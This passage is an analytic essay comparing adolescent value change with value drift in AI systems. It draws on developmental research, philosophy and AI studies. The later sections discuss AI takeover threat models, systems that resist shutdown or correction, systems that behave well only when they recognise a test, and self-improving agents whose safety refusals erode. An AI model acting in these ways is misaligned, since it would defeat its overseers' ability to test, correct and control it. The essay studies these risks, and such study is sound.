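A 2006 American study by Johanne Boisjoly and colleagues comes closer to an experiment, because the university had assigned roommates at random. It reported that white students given black roommates later supported affirmative action more than other white students did. Living with different people can therefore change political opinions. But the students may have learned from their roommates as well as grown closer to them, and the effects of surroundings and understanding are hard to separate because friends supply many of the arguments that people reason with.

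### One timeline

The table puts the ages from all these lines of research together.

| What changes | When |
|---|---|
| School test scores | Fastest from 6 to 10, then more slowly |
| Openness to change | Rises from about 7 |
| Puberty | Begins between 8 and 14 |
| Self-enhancement | Starts to rise at about 10, falls in adulthood |
| Executive function | Improves fast from 10 to 15, levels off by 18 to 20 |
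| Brain's response to winning | Peaks between about 15 and 17 in the Leiden scans |
| Hedonism | Rises from 10 to 12, falls from 15 to 18 |
| Sensation seeking | Peaks at 15 or 19, depending on the study |
| Active identity exploration | Most common at 19 |
| Party loyalty | Less stable from 18 to 26 than in the following decade |
| Average values | Keep changing until about 40 |

No single account fits the whole table. Openness to change begins to rise before most children reach puberty, when school test scores are improving fast. This fits the reasoning account, although children also meet new people when they start school. The rise in self-enhancement and the rise and fall of hedonism fit the puberty account better, at least in timing. The later changes fit the surroundings account best, because identity exploration and political change are most common around the age when people leave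 home, after executive function has nearly stopped improving.

The reasoning account could explain why values change at 25 by appealing to knowledge, which keeps growing after executive function levels off and is closer to what Benson-Tilsen means by understanding. But knowledge grows at almost every age, so this version of the account predicts very little about when values change, and the timeline is at most weak evidence for it.

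Even if reasoning and values changed at the same ages, that would not prove that better reasoning caused the change in values. Suppose researchers test equal numbers of pupils at each age from 12 to 18. Reasoning and the importance pupils give to power both rise by 0.25 standard deviations a year, but the two are unrelated among pupils of the same age. They will still correlate at 0.20 across the whole sample, because older pupils score higher on both. If each rose by 0.5 standard deviations a year, the correlation would be 0.50. Anything else that rises with age, such as shoe size, would also correlate with the importance of power.

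A change in values can also improve reasoning. A girl who decides she wants to run her own life may read, argue and plan more, and get better at all three. The evidence that better reasoning changes values is stronger if reasoning improves before values change than if both happen at the same time. But a hidden cause, such as a new school, may affect both, and affect reasoning sooner.

The third premise is therefore unproven. Arguments can change what people do, and new concepts probably help teenagers apply old values to new questions. But the experiments that most clearly change drives or opinions use hormones or new companions, and no study shows that better reasoning causes much of the change in teenagers' values. The evidence doesn't rule this out either, since nobody seems to have run a study that could.

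## Whether a change the adult endorses counts as a loss

Most adults presumably do not want to return to the values they had at ten. People who say that growing up preserves values could therefore reply that the changes of adolescence do no damage, since adults are usually glad to have gone through them.

Stuart Armstrong's own views show how awkward this reply is. He would pity an old person whose values had not changed since eighteen, and would seriously worry about one whose values had not changed since five. Yet he thinks many pre-adolescents would refuse adolescence if they could, and he expects people to lock in their values once technology lets them. If he could do this himself, he would leave room for moral progress but would not let his values change too much from where they started.

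One of his readers felt no such pity, and admired an acquaintance who would probably say his values had not changed since he was twelve. Another remembered vowing in sixth grade never to give up childhood ambitions, but gave them up because they later seemed too modest.

A woman who is glad that her values changed admits that they changed, so her approval can't make the claim of stability literally true. It might support the weaker claim that growing up changes values without betraying them. The broken vow fits this claim well, since a child who wants to aim high can accept "you weren't aiming high enough" as a reason to drop an ambition. But people also change their values for reasons they would have rejected as children.

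### One change and four judges

Suppose Ruth grows up in a devout family. At ten she prays every night, gives some of her pocket money to the poor and wants above all to please God. At 28 she no longer believes in God, works for a homeless charity and is glad she left the church.

| Judge | Likely verdict | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth at ten | A disaster | She has never lived the later life |
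| Ruth at 28 | A liberation | The change produced the values she judges by |
| Her parents | A loss, if they are still devout | They judge by their own hopes for her |
| An outsider | Depends on the outsider's own views | The outsider's standard also needs defending |

A ten-year-old has a strong claim to be heard on whether a later change in her values is a loss, since the values are hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. He asks his wife to regard him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. But if earlier selves could veto changes to their values, a five-year-old who enjoys tormenting his sister could rule out ever becoming kind.

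People don't apply a consistent rule about earlier selves. They seem to defer to a person's earlier values only when they have already decided that the person is in decline. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) discusses people with dementia who no longer care about things that used to matter to them. Carers wonder whether to follow the patient's former values, although we ordinarily ignore what people used to care about when we ask what is good for them. We don't, for example, consult an adult's childhood values before choosing her a birthday present.

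The judges may even disagree about how much Ruth has changed. The encyclopedia describes experiments in which people treated moral character as central to who someone is, and saw negative or unwanted changes as more drastic than welcome ones. So Ruth's mother might say her daughter has become a different person, while Ruth feels much the same as before.

### What approval afterwards can show

Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, imagines a drug that leads people to make terrible choices, to be happy with those choices, and to be glad they took the drug. Their gladness is no reason to take it. Similarly, if someone corrupted an agent's values, the agent would judge the corruption by its new values and would probably approve.

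Ruth hasn't taken a drug, and perhaps only reasonable approval should count. Harman gives an example that is harder to answer this way. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby knows she would love the child and never wish she had waited. Her gladness would be reasonable, but she should still wait. If she did wait, she would probably be glad of that too, so she can't decide by predicting whether she would be glad.

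Such reasoning rests on the tempting principle that you should want now whatever you expect to reasonably want in the future, provided that you will then be at least as well placed to judge. Harman rejects the principle, but people would also disagree about whether adolescence meets its condition. Ruth at 28 knows far more than she did at ten about history, other religions and her own temperament. Her mother can accept this and still deny that Ruth has become a better judge of what matters.

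*Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) describes an old French circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Howard argues that a child's later approval can help to justify a parent's decision only if the parent also considers how the child would feel in the other relevant futures. If his father had left his legs alone, the clown would presumably have been appalled at the idea of breaking them. Ruth, by contrast, would probably also have been glad if she had stayed in the church, so her actual gladness is little evidence of which life was better.

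Regret seems more informative than endorsement, but a thorough change may leave none. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, includes instructions for deciding whether a chatbot has distorted someone's values. The signs include a user who later feels "talked into" a moral position or resents having deferred to the chatbot, and the user has to connect the regret to the chatbot. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it can't detect a user who was won over so completely that she has no regrets.

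Trusting a change only if both the earlier and later selves approve can fail, as Richard Pettigrew (2022) shows in *Nudging for changing selves*. A person rates life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120, but having a child would lower those ratings to 12 and 8. This person prefers parenthood both before and after having the child, yet would rate their life as a parent at only 12, whereas they would have continued to rate a child-free life at 120. For Ruth, the test is too strict, because at ten she would have refused to lose her faith for any reason.

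### Losing a belief or losing a value

Some of what happened to Ruth may not be a change in values. Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, gives the example of someone who wants a yellow box because it has chocolates in it, and loses interest on learning that it is empty. That person still likes chocolate as much as before. Ruth may similarly have stopped praying because she concluded that nobody was listening.

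We could test this by asking Ruth what she would do if she became convinced again that God exists. If she would go back to her prayers, she still wants to please God and only her belief has changed. If she says she would disobey any god who told her to shun her gay brother, then obedience no longer comes first for her.

A defender of stability could go further and say that Ruth had her adult values all along and only discovered them. The economist Robin Hanson leans this way in *Aspiration*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, in conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard. Someone who thinks he dislikes mushrooms, and then enjoys a sauce that turns out to be full of them, has learned something about his tastes. Hanson suspects that much of what looks like a change in values is learning of this kind, and he isn't convinced that the difference between the two matters much.

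Ammann answers that a child's adult values were not already there in hidden form, because the same child could have developed different ones. A child who hates all violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down. Ruth's pity for the poor could have led her into a convent as easily as into a secular charity. She could have said in either life that she had found out what she really cared about, so her saying it now is weak evidence that her values did not change.

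### Old values inside broader ones

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A childhood wish to win games may grow into a wish for large achievements, and concern for people nearby may widen to include strangers. The agent has to balance simplicity against keeping the values it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism.

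At ten, Ruth has five rules: tell the truth, share, visit the sick, honour her parents and keep the Sabbath. By 28 she sees the first four as ways of caring about people. The Sabbath rule doesn't fit, so she drops it. She also stops trying to please God. Ngo would expect this, since he thinks it would be very odd for an atheist to care about carrying out God's wishes. On his account, most of Ruth's morality survives in a new form, but her worship does not.

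The surviving rules may be less secure than they look. In another of Ngo's examples, a person who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian (someone who cares mainly about maximizing welfare) and decides that honesty matters only as a means. That person starts lying whenever a lie is useful. Honesty is still among their values, but it now has little effect on what they do. Ruth's mother would learn more from seeing whether her daughter tells an awkward truth than from hearing her praise honesty.

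One critic objected that a mind has no reason to let this happen, because it could keep caring about its original values and use the broad one only as a shortcut for quick decisions. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to keep as they are. When two rules conflict and neither has clear priority, a person can revise them or put up with values that don't quite make sense. Ruth meets this problem the first time her mother asks whether she still prays, because the honest answer will hurt.

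Ngo admits the theory is speculative. He thinks people systematize their morals much more than, say, their taste in food. One reader replied that this may be true only of modern, educated Westerners. The theory may describe a student who argues about ethics better than a teenager whose friends simply matter more to her than they used to.

### How the change came about

It is also possible to set aside what Ruth came to value and ask how she came to value it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper by Ammann, holds that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not. Ammann explains the difference elsewhere with three people who come to love jazz:

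- One suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he hears it.
- Another joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it.
- The third watches whatever a video site recommends and gradually becomes obsessed.

The first person could have stopped at any point, while the cult badly weakened its member's ability to stop. Ammann finds the third case ambiguous.

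By this standard, Ruth's change is legitimate if she read, argued and doubted for several years and could have gone back to church whenever she liked. It is illegitimate if a domineering boyfriend cut her off from her family until she gave up her faith, even if she ended up with the same opinions. The standard is harder to apply to her childhood faith, since she did little to choose it. Ammann says the account still needs testing on parenting and education.

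Puberty is a problem too, because a child can't ordinarily stop it halfway. One reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping in the middle is dangerous, and suggested that such a change could be acceptable if the person would endorse it both now and with much fuller knowledge. Ammann found this appealing but doubted whether anyone could know what a better-informed self would endorse, or whether there was only one such self.

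Callard requires more than the freedom to stop. Aspiration, in her sense, is the work of coming to value something new for its own sake. Learning to enjoy exercise in order to be healthy doesn't count, because health was the aim all along. Callard says the aspirant begins with an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Ruth is an aspirant if at sixteen she dimly sees something good in thinking for herself, and works at it. Her younger self then helps bring about the change, so it would be odd to describe it as something done to her. But if her faith faded because she moved to a city where nobody she knew went to church, Callard's account gives no reason to call the change her achievement.

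Callard thinks people can aspire to lose a value, but she is less confident about this than about gaining one. She told Hanson that her book has only one example of it, and that she has doubts about that example. At least half of Ruth's story is about loss. Aspiration doesn't guarantee a good result either, since a boy can work just as earnestly at admiring a cruel movement because he thinks he sees something noble in it.

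### Comparing two lives

L. A. Paul's account of transformative experience gives reason to doubt that Ruth was ever able to compare the two lives. In Paul's sense, a transformative experience teaches people something they could not have learned without having it, and also changes their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites philosophers who add religious conversion. If losing a faith is similar, a devout ten-year-old can't know what it is like to live contentedly without God, and her horror at the idea is weak evidence that she would be worse off. Critics reply that people can learn a good deal from similar experiences and from other people's reports, so Ruth might learn something about such a life from contented atheists in her family.

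Paul suggests that someone facing such a choice could make it to discover who she will become. That might give Ruth a way to decide, but it doesn't settle whether she lost anything. The philosopher Chan comes closer to an answer in discussing Pascal's Wager, the argument that unbelievers should try to believe because the reward of heaven is infinite. Chan objects that faith would turn the unbeliever into a different person in the sense that matters for self-interest, so the reward would go to somebody else. By the same reasoning, the secular adult's happiness doesn't compensate the devout child.

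Pettigrew thinks the two selves can be weighed against each other. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for all of them. The present self owes some weight to future selves because they live with the results, and to past selves if it benefits from their sacrifices. It values a possible life by taking a weighted average of the ratings that the selves within that life would give it. In the parenthood example, if the present self has three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 99 and staying child-free scores 120, so the method avoids the double test's mistake.

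Suppose Ruth at ten could choose whether to lose her faith later. If she stays devout, she will rate that life at 60 at every age. She rates the secular life at 20 now but would rate it at 90 once she was living it. If her ten-year-old self has weight w, then

value of the secular life = 20w + 90(1 − w)

| Weight of the ten-year-old | Secular life | Devout life | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 37.5 | 60 | Devout |
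| 1/2 | 55 | 60 | Devout |
| 1/4 | 72.5 | 60 | Secular |

The verdict changes when the weight given to the child falls below three-sevenths, or about 43 per cent. Pettigrew's rules allow weights above and below that threshold, so they don't decide the case, but they do prevent the adult from ignoring the child completely. Ruth owes something to the ten-year-old who practised hymns every evening if that practice is why she now earns part of her living as a pianist.

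Paul objects that the method treats a person's future selves like strangers whose interests she has to balance, and assumes their ratings share a common scale. A 90 from an easily pleased adult may mean less than a 60 from a solemn child. Pettigrew has proposed a way to match the scales, but nobody has shown that such comparisons work.

His rules also let the present self give no weight to a self whose values it finds morally abhorrent, and this exception brings back the problem of corruption. A reformed bully can use it to disregard the boy he used to be, but so can a man who was kind as a boy and grew up to despise kindness.

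### What a parent would need to see preserved

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, argues that good caregivers don't try to produce copies of themselves. Each generation grows up in slightly different conditions from the last and has to invent some of its own goals and norms. Caregivers pass on what earlier generations valued and also give children a protected place to experiment. When this goes well, the child becomes a person who shares the caregivers' values but can change or even reject them. On this view, Ruth's parents may have raised her well even though she left their church, and children's resemblance to their parents is a poor measure of how well they were raised.

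Not every rejection can count as a success, though. Gopnik says that the changing goals of successive generations have so far mostly served the whole human community. A daughter who gave up both her parents' religion and their concern for other people would not fit that description.

To decide whether the upbringing succeeded, Ruth's mother could check whether several things have survived. Ruth should still mind when people suffer, even if helping them brings her no thanks. She should care about her parents when she needs nothing from them. Her reasons for leaving the church should start from something she learned at home, such as the rule that you don't say what you don't believe. She should also still be able to change her mind, because if no argument could move her, she would have lost the freedom that let her leave.

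These things matter more than whether she kept the family's creed. Suppose Ruth has another brother, who has never missed a service and uses scripture to humiliate his wife. A values questionnaire might well score him as the more stable of the two because he still rates tradition highly, but his mother has more reason to think she failed with him.

Some parents would reject this standard. If Ruth's mother believes that salvation depends on faith, then in her view Ruth has lost what matters most, and no amount of kindness makes up for it. Ruth's approval of the change doesn't make up for it either, because her mother sees that approval as part of what went wrong. Anyone who needs a particular aim to persist, as the designers of an AI system may, is closer to the mother's position than to Gopnik's.

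## What adolescence can show about AI

The fourth premise of the objection from adolescence is that the link between better reasoning and changed values would also hold in an AI system as its capabilities grew. Research on teenagers hasn't established which cause changes their values most, and each possible cause has a different counterpart in how people build and use AI.

| If this changes teenagers' values | The AI counterpart is | An AI's values would be at risk |
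|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | Any gain in capability | Whenever the system gets more capable |
| Hormones on a biological schedule | A developer who changes the reward signal partway through training | When the developer makes such a change |
| New company, freedom and choices | Deployment in new conditions with new options | When the system's situation changes |

The ambitious version of the objection depends on a danger that comes with capability itself, and only the cause in the first row would produce one. If another cause is responsible, adolescence still illustrates a hazard for AI, but a system could face that hazard without becoming any more capable.

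### If better reasoning revises values

The reasoning account applies most directly to AI because it doesn't depend on biology. A fifteen-year-old whose idea of fair shares doesn't settle what a surgeon should earn has to extend the idea somehow, and so would any other mind in her position. A more capable system will think of more questions that its original values don't settle. Training the system differently might change its answers, but it would still need to answer those questions.

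The best reply is that AI systems learn in a different order. A child cares about fairness years before she understands wages. A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict a huge amount of human writing, including text about wages, taxes and moral philosophy. This stage, called pretraining, usually comes before its developers train it to behave in any particular way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this early grasp of concepts such as honesty makes them more likely to shape an AI's motives, though he accepts that a system can understand honesty without caring about it. The reply also covers only ideas that people have already written about. A system that came up with new ideas would encounter them after its values had formed, as the fifteen-year-old does.

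*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 language models and found that the more capable ones tended to have more consistent preferences. This is closer to the reverse of what we might expect if gains in capability unsettled values. The researchers wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. A model's preferences are inconsistent if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles were rarer in more capable models, and in the largest they made up less than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes. Larger models also tended to be more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed.

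Mazeika and colleagues provide evidence about coherence, and only indirectly about stability. They compared different models instead of following one as it improved, much as a survey might compare ten-year-olds with twenty-year-olds. Young people with coherent values change them less, so coherent models may too. But a firmly held preference can still be bad. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and developers would find such a preference harder to correct in a system that resisted correction.

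These preferences may also have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences, then gave them writing tasks, such as essays and translations, in an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Language models that didn't know which outcome was at stake judged the entries. They picked the one written for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce.

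The models could write better entries when told to try hard, and these won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with entries written without that instruction. Entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent against entries with no cause attached, so some consequences did affect the work, but the models' own rankings did not. If a value is what someone treats as important across situations, a ranking that matters only when a researcher asks for it hardly qualifies. Researchers may learn more by watching what models choose to do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from choices between uncertain actions describe models' later actions much better than the preferences the models state.

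*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that a model is developing fixed goals because it is becoming more coherent. On an artificial task, larger models made much smaller systematic errors, but their random errors shrank less. A system that consistently pursued a wrong goal should make systematic errors, so this is mild evidence that larger models' remaining failures mostly have other causes.

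### If a biological schedule changes the drives

Puberty changes what a child finds rewarding after she has formed values, and developers do something similar to language models. After pretraining, they usually train a model to imitate good answers, then switch to rewarding it for answers that people prefer or for completing tasks. In its strongest form, the comparison implies that all of today's models go through a kind of puberty, and that values from an earlier stage may not survive a later one.

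One reply is that if a danger arises only when a developer changes the reward, capability alone doesn't cause it. Developers also have more control than parents, because they can save a copy of a model, change the reward, compare the two versions and go back if they dislike the result.

In experiments, a new training signal sometimes erases learned conduct and sometimes barely changes it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes simulated learners that learned rules of conduct from humans and then entered an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. At one learning speed, some of the networks went from breaking the rules less than 0.7 per cent of the time to 99.9 per cent. A network that kept replaying all its earlier training alongside the new task broke them at most 0.01 per cent of the time.

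In language models, the result depends on the kind of training. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected survey questions that most American Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They trained eleven copies of one model on different mixtures of the two parties' answers, so that some copies almost always gave the Democrats' answer and others never did. They then trained each copy further, again on varying mixtures, to find out what would make it even-handed.

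| Further training | What made the model even-handed |
|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | A roughly even mixture, whatever the starting point |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | A clear majority of opposing answers, if the model began with an extreme leaning |
| Reinforcement learning | From some starting points, no mixture was enough |

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers it produces itself, is the closest of these to a change in what feels rewarding. Liu and colleagues note that it gives a model less to learn from when most of the model's answers are the same. A strong preference may therefore limit how much this training can change it, much as a boy who refuses to try olives can't learn to like them.

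The content of the new signal also matters. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked several models' stances on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Imitation training quickly set those stances. In one model, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearing its peak within the first tenth of the training. Later training on a popular dataset of preferred and rejected answers changed the stances little, because both kinds of answer expressed nearly the same values. The stances did shift when the researchers made the two kinds of answer express sharply different values.

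Even training that has nothing to do with values can weaken them. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained some models from the start of pretraining on documents of which about a tenth included short moral reflections expressing the intended values. Other models got the same reflections only in the last stage of pretraining. The models that got them from the start chose the risky option in moral dilemmas less often, by about 4 percentage points in small models and 19 in larger ones. The researchers then trained all the larger models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of them did worse on tests of values afterwards, although the models that got the reflections from the start stayed ahead. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples, the models recovered most of the loss.

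Teenagers who take up chemistry don't become less honest, so this kind of forgetting seems to be a weakness of neural networks that adolescents don't share. It does give the objector a case in which learning leads to a loss of values, but the models hadn't learned anything that gave them a reason to drop those values. It is also uncertain how much an early start helps. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models gave misaligned answers 13.2 per cent of the time when examples of good AI behaviour appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2 per cent when they appeared only at the end.

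### If new surroundings do the work

A model that leaves the laboratory resembles a teenager who leaves home. It interacts with new people and may gain access to email, money or other software, which gives it options its developers never tested. In the strongest version of this comparison, a model behaves well in training partly because it has no tempting alternative, so its good behaviour there shows little about what it will do once it has one.

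The best reply is that new behavior in a new setting doesn't require new values, just as the driving-game players didn't need new values to take more risks when others were present. Developers can also test a model in many settings before releasing it, though not in settings nobody has thought of.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' preferences depend on the setting. Five models chose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 50, either in reply to a bare question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The correlation between a model's rankings in two different settings averaged 0.96. As with teenagers' values, part of that agreement comes from items that almost everyone ranks alike, since models generally put saving lives above receiving money and receiving money above debt.

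The finer rankings changed a good deal. On average, 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three settings.

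Claude was also the most sensitive to its setting, and the smallest model was the least. More capable models may have preferences that are more coherent within each situation but depend more on the situation. Five models are too few to establish that. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the models' preferences changed or only their predictions of what the reader of a school essay expects. Either way, the change can reverse with the next question, whereas a young person who loses her faith after leaving home usually doesn't regain it on her next visit.

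### Learning alone and learning under supervision

In his review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes suggests that optimists and pessimists disagree largely because they imagine different amounts of supervision. People can learn without a teacher. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they think of ideas, judge which ones make sense, and build on those. Byrnes expects future AI systems to do this in every field, and he thinks it will strain their motives far more than any training that people direct.

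Byrnes illustrates the strain with a demigod called Ev, who designed humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted them to spread their genes, so she gave them innate drives such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She checked that they behaved as she intended in Africa at the time, then left them alone. When she returns today, the drives are the same, but people satisfy them with ice cream and video games and take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Ev stands for AI developers, and a human lifetime of learning stands for training. Like Pope, Byrnes considers lifetime learning a closer comparison to training than evolution is.

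The drives in this story stayed the same, but people changed their own surroundings by inventing things. The first and third rows of the table therefore overlap for a system that learns by itself, because greater capability gives it new options that test its old motives. A critic could accept that surroundings cause most of the change in teenagers and still expect capability to disturb an AI's conduct.

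Under close supervision, a person can decide whether to allow each new option an AI system discovers. Most optimists picture the future this way. Byrnes agrees that this describes the AI systems he knew, which depended on people to judge their ideas, but he expects it to stop being true. Since he wrote, AI systems have proved long-standing mathematical conjectures for the first time. However, software can check a proof, and nothing comparable can check a business strategy or a moral argument.

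Optimists can also hope that good motives will survive unsupervised learning, which Byrnes considers possible but not safe to assume. Developers might also do better than Ev by giving a system an explicit goal. He leans towards pessimism about this because there is no historical example of a mind that kept an installed goal through repeated changes in its understanding. Finally, he suggests building AI with humanlike social instincts and accepting whatever it comes to want, as parents do when they leave the future to their children. This would make the changes of adolescence acceptable without preventing them.

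There is some direct evidence that unsupervised improvement can weaken safe conduct. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let an AI agent work through three rounds of software problems and write down strategies for later use. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4 per cent when it had its notes. Nobody had retrained the underlying model, so removing the notes should restore the old behaviour. In a separate test, models that were trained on coding problems they had invented themselves became gradually less safe over 200 steps.

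The agents also learned bad habits from success. An agent giving medical advice had a record of satisfying users by reassuring them, so it told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Shao and colleagues had written that record by hand, so the case shows that experience can mislead an agent but not how often it would. None of this required a new terminal value. The medical agent had learned reassurance as a means that usually went with success, and kept using it where it was useless.

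### Experiments on models compared with the human example

These experiments are already more informative about today's AI systems than adolescence is. Researchers can start from identical copies of a system and change only the reward, the setting or the order of training. Because nobody can do this with teenagers, studying them could not have shown what researchers have found in AI systems, that replaying a few old examples can preserve behavior and that one training method overwrites a preference that another leaves intact.

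But no study has tracked one system's values through a large gain in general capability while holding everything else constant. Mazeika's models differed in many ways besides capability, and the self-improving agents got better mainly at programming. The experiments also measured survey answers, refusals and choices between imaginary outcomes, which may reveal little about what a system would do with real power. People are still the only minds we can observe learning for decades, largely on their own judgement. The human example therefore remains useful for thinking about AI systems that learn this way, as long as we allow for how they differ from children.

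### How children differ from AI systems

An adult can do far more than a child, but she lives among other adults who are about as capable. If her values change for the worse, her neighbours, her employer and the police limit the harm. A system much more capable than everyone around it would face no such check, so the decency of most adults is weak evidence about how it would behave. This difference supports the pessimists' view, though less so if developers can restrict what the system can do.

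People also inherit similar drives. Byrnes traces our most cherished values to innate social instincts, which may carry a child's concern for others through adolescence. An AI has no such instincts unless somebody designs them or it picks up a substitute from human writing, and this too supports the pessimists. But an AI doesn't go through puberty, so if hormones cause most of the change in teenagers, it should be steadier than a teenager, which supports the optimists.

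The step from child to adult may be small beside the step from human to superhuman ability. Suppose that a gain as large as the one in adolescence leaves a particular value intact 95 per cent of the time, and that a system goes through 20 such gains. If the risk is the same each time and the gains are independent, the value survives all of them with probability

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

If a system has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its values through each gain in capability, it has about an 82 per cent chance of keeping them through twenty gains. A record that looks reassuring over a single childhood can therefore be poor over a long series of improvements. This supports the pessimists, but the calculation assumes that the risk never falls and that nobody repairs the damage between gains. People's values settle as they get older, even while their knowledge grows, and developers could test a system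 after each gain and retrain it if necessary.

That ability to test and retrain is the optimists' strongest point, because parents have nothing like it. But testing fails if the system behaves well only because it recognises the test, just as a grandmother can't tell how a teenager usually behaves if the teenager is polite only during her visits.

### How human-like an AI's motives need to be

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligent system acting on them would create a world of almost no value to people. Carlsmith thinks AI motives may well be strange, and he accepts that a system that pursued even slightly wrong goals as far as possible would cause disaster. But he denies that anyone needs to build a system that pursues its own goals that far.

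He would aim for AI that follows instructions safely. Above all, it must reject what he calls rogue options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, and it can do this without sharing human tastes or ideals. He compares it to image-recognition software, which can be reliable enough for ordinary use even though carefully altered pictures can fool it in ways that would never fool a person. Similarly, an AI with odd motives may be safe if it behaves well in the situations that actually arise.

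Carlsmith wants the refusal to depend on the act itself, so an agent that rejects lying in this way won't tell one lie now to prevent five later. The agent may still have some ambition that power would serve, but it won't try to seize power if its aversion to the necessary acts and its fear of failing together outweigh that ambition. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to find takeover so easy that a little ambition would be enough. Carlsmith thinks this is less likely for systems of intermediate ability, especially if developers limit the systems' options.

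By this standard, much of what changes in adolescence wouldn't matter. A daughter can change her religion, friends and plans, and her parents can still trust her not to rob anyone. But safe instruction-following also requires a willingness to accept correction, and teenagers seem to lose some of that early, judging by the fall in compliance in the Norwegian personality study. Most people's reluctance to injure others appears more stable. If AI systems followed the same course, they would become harder to correct well before they became cruel, which would already be a problem for developers who rely on correcting their mistakes.

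People will also find it harder to predict how strange motives apply in a new situation. A system that won't lie may find a way to mislead people that doesn't count as lying by its own definition, and the more routes to power it has, the less any list of forbidden acts will help. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that such systems would turn down power. He still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on this in AI that is smarter than people, and if early systems force developers to do so, he wants them to stop quickly.
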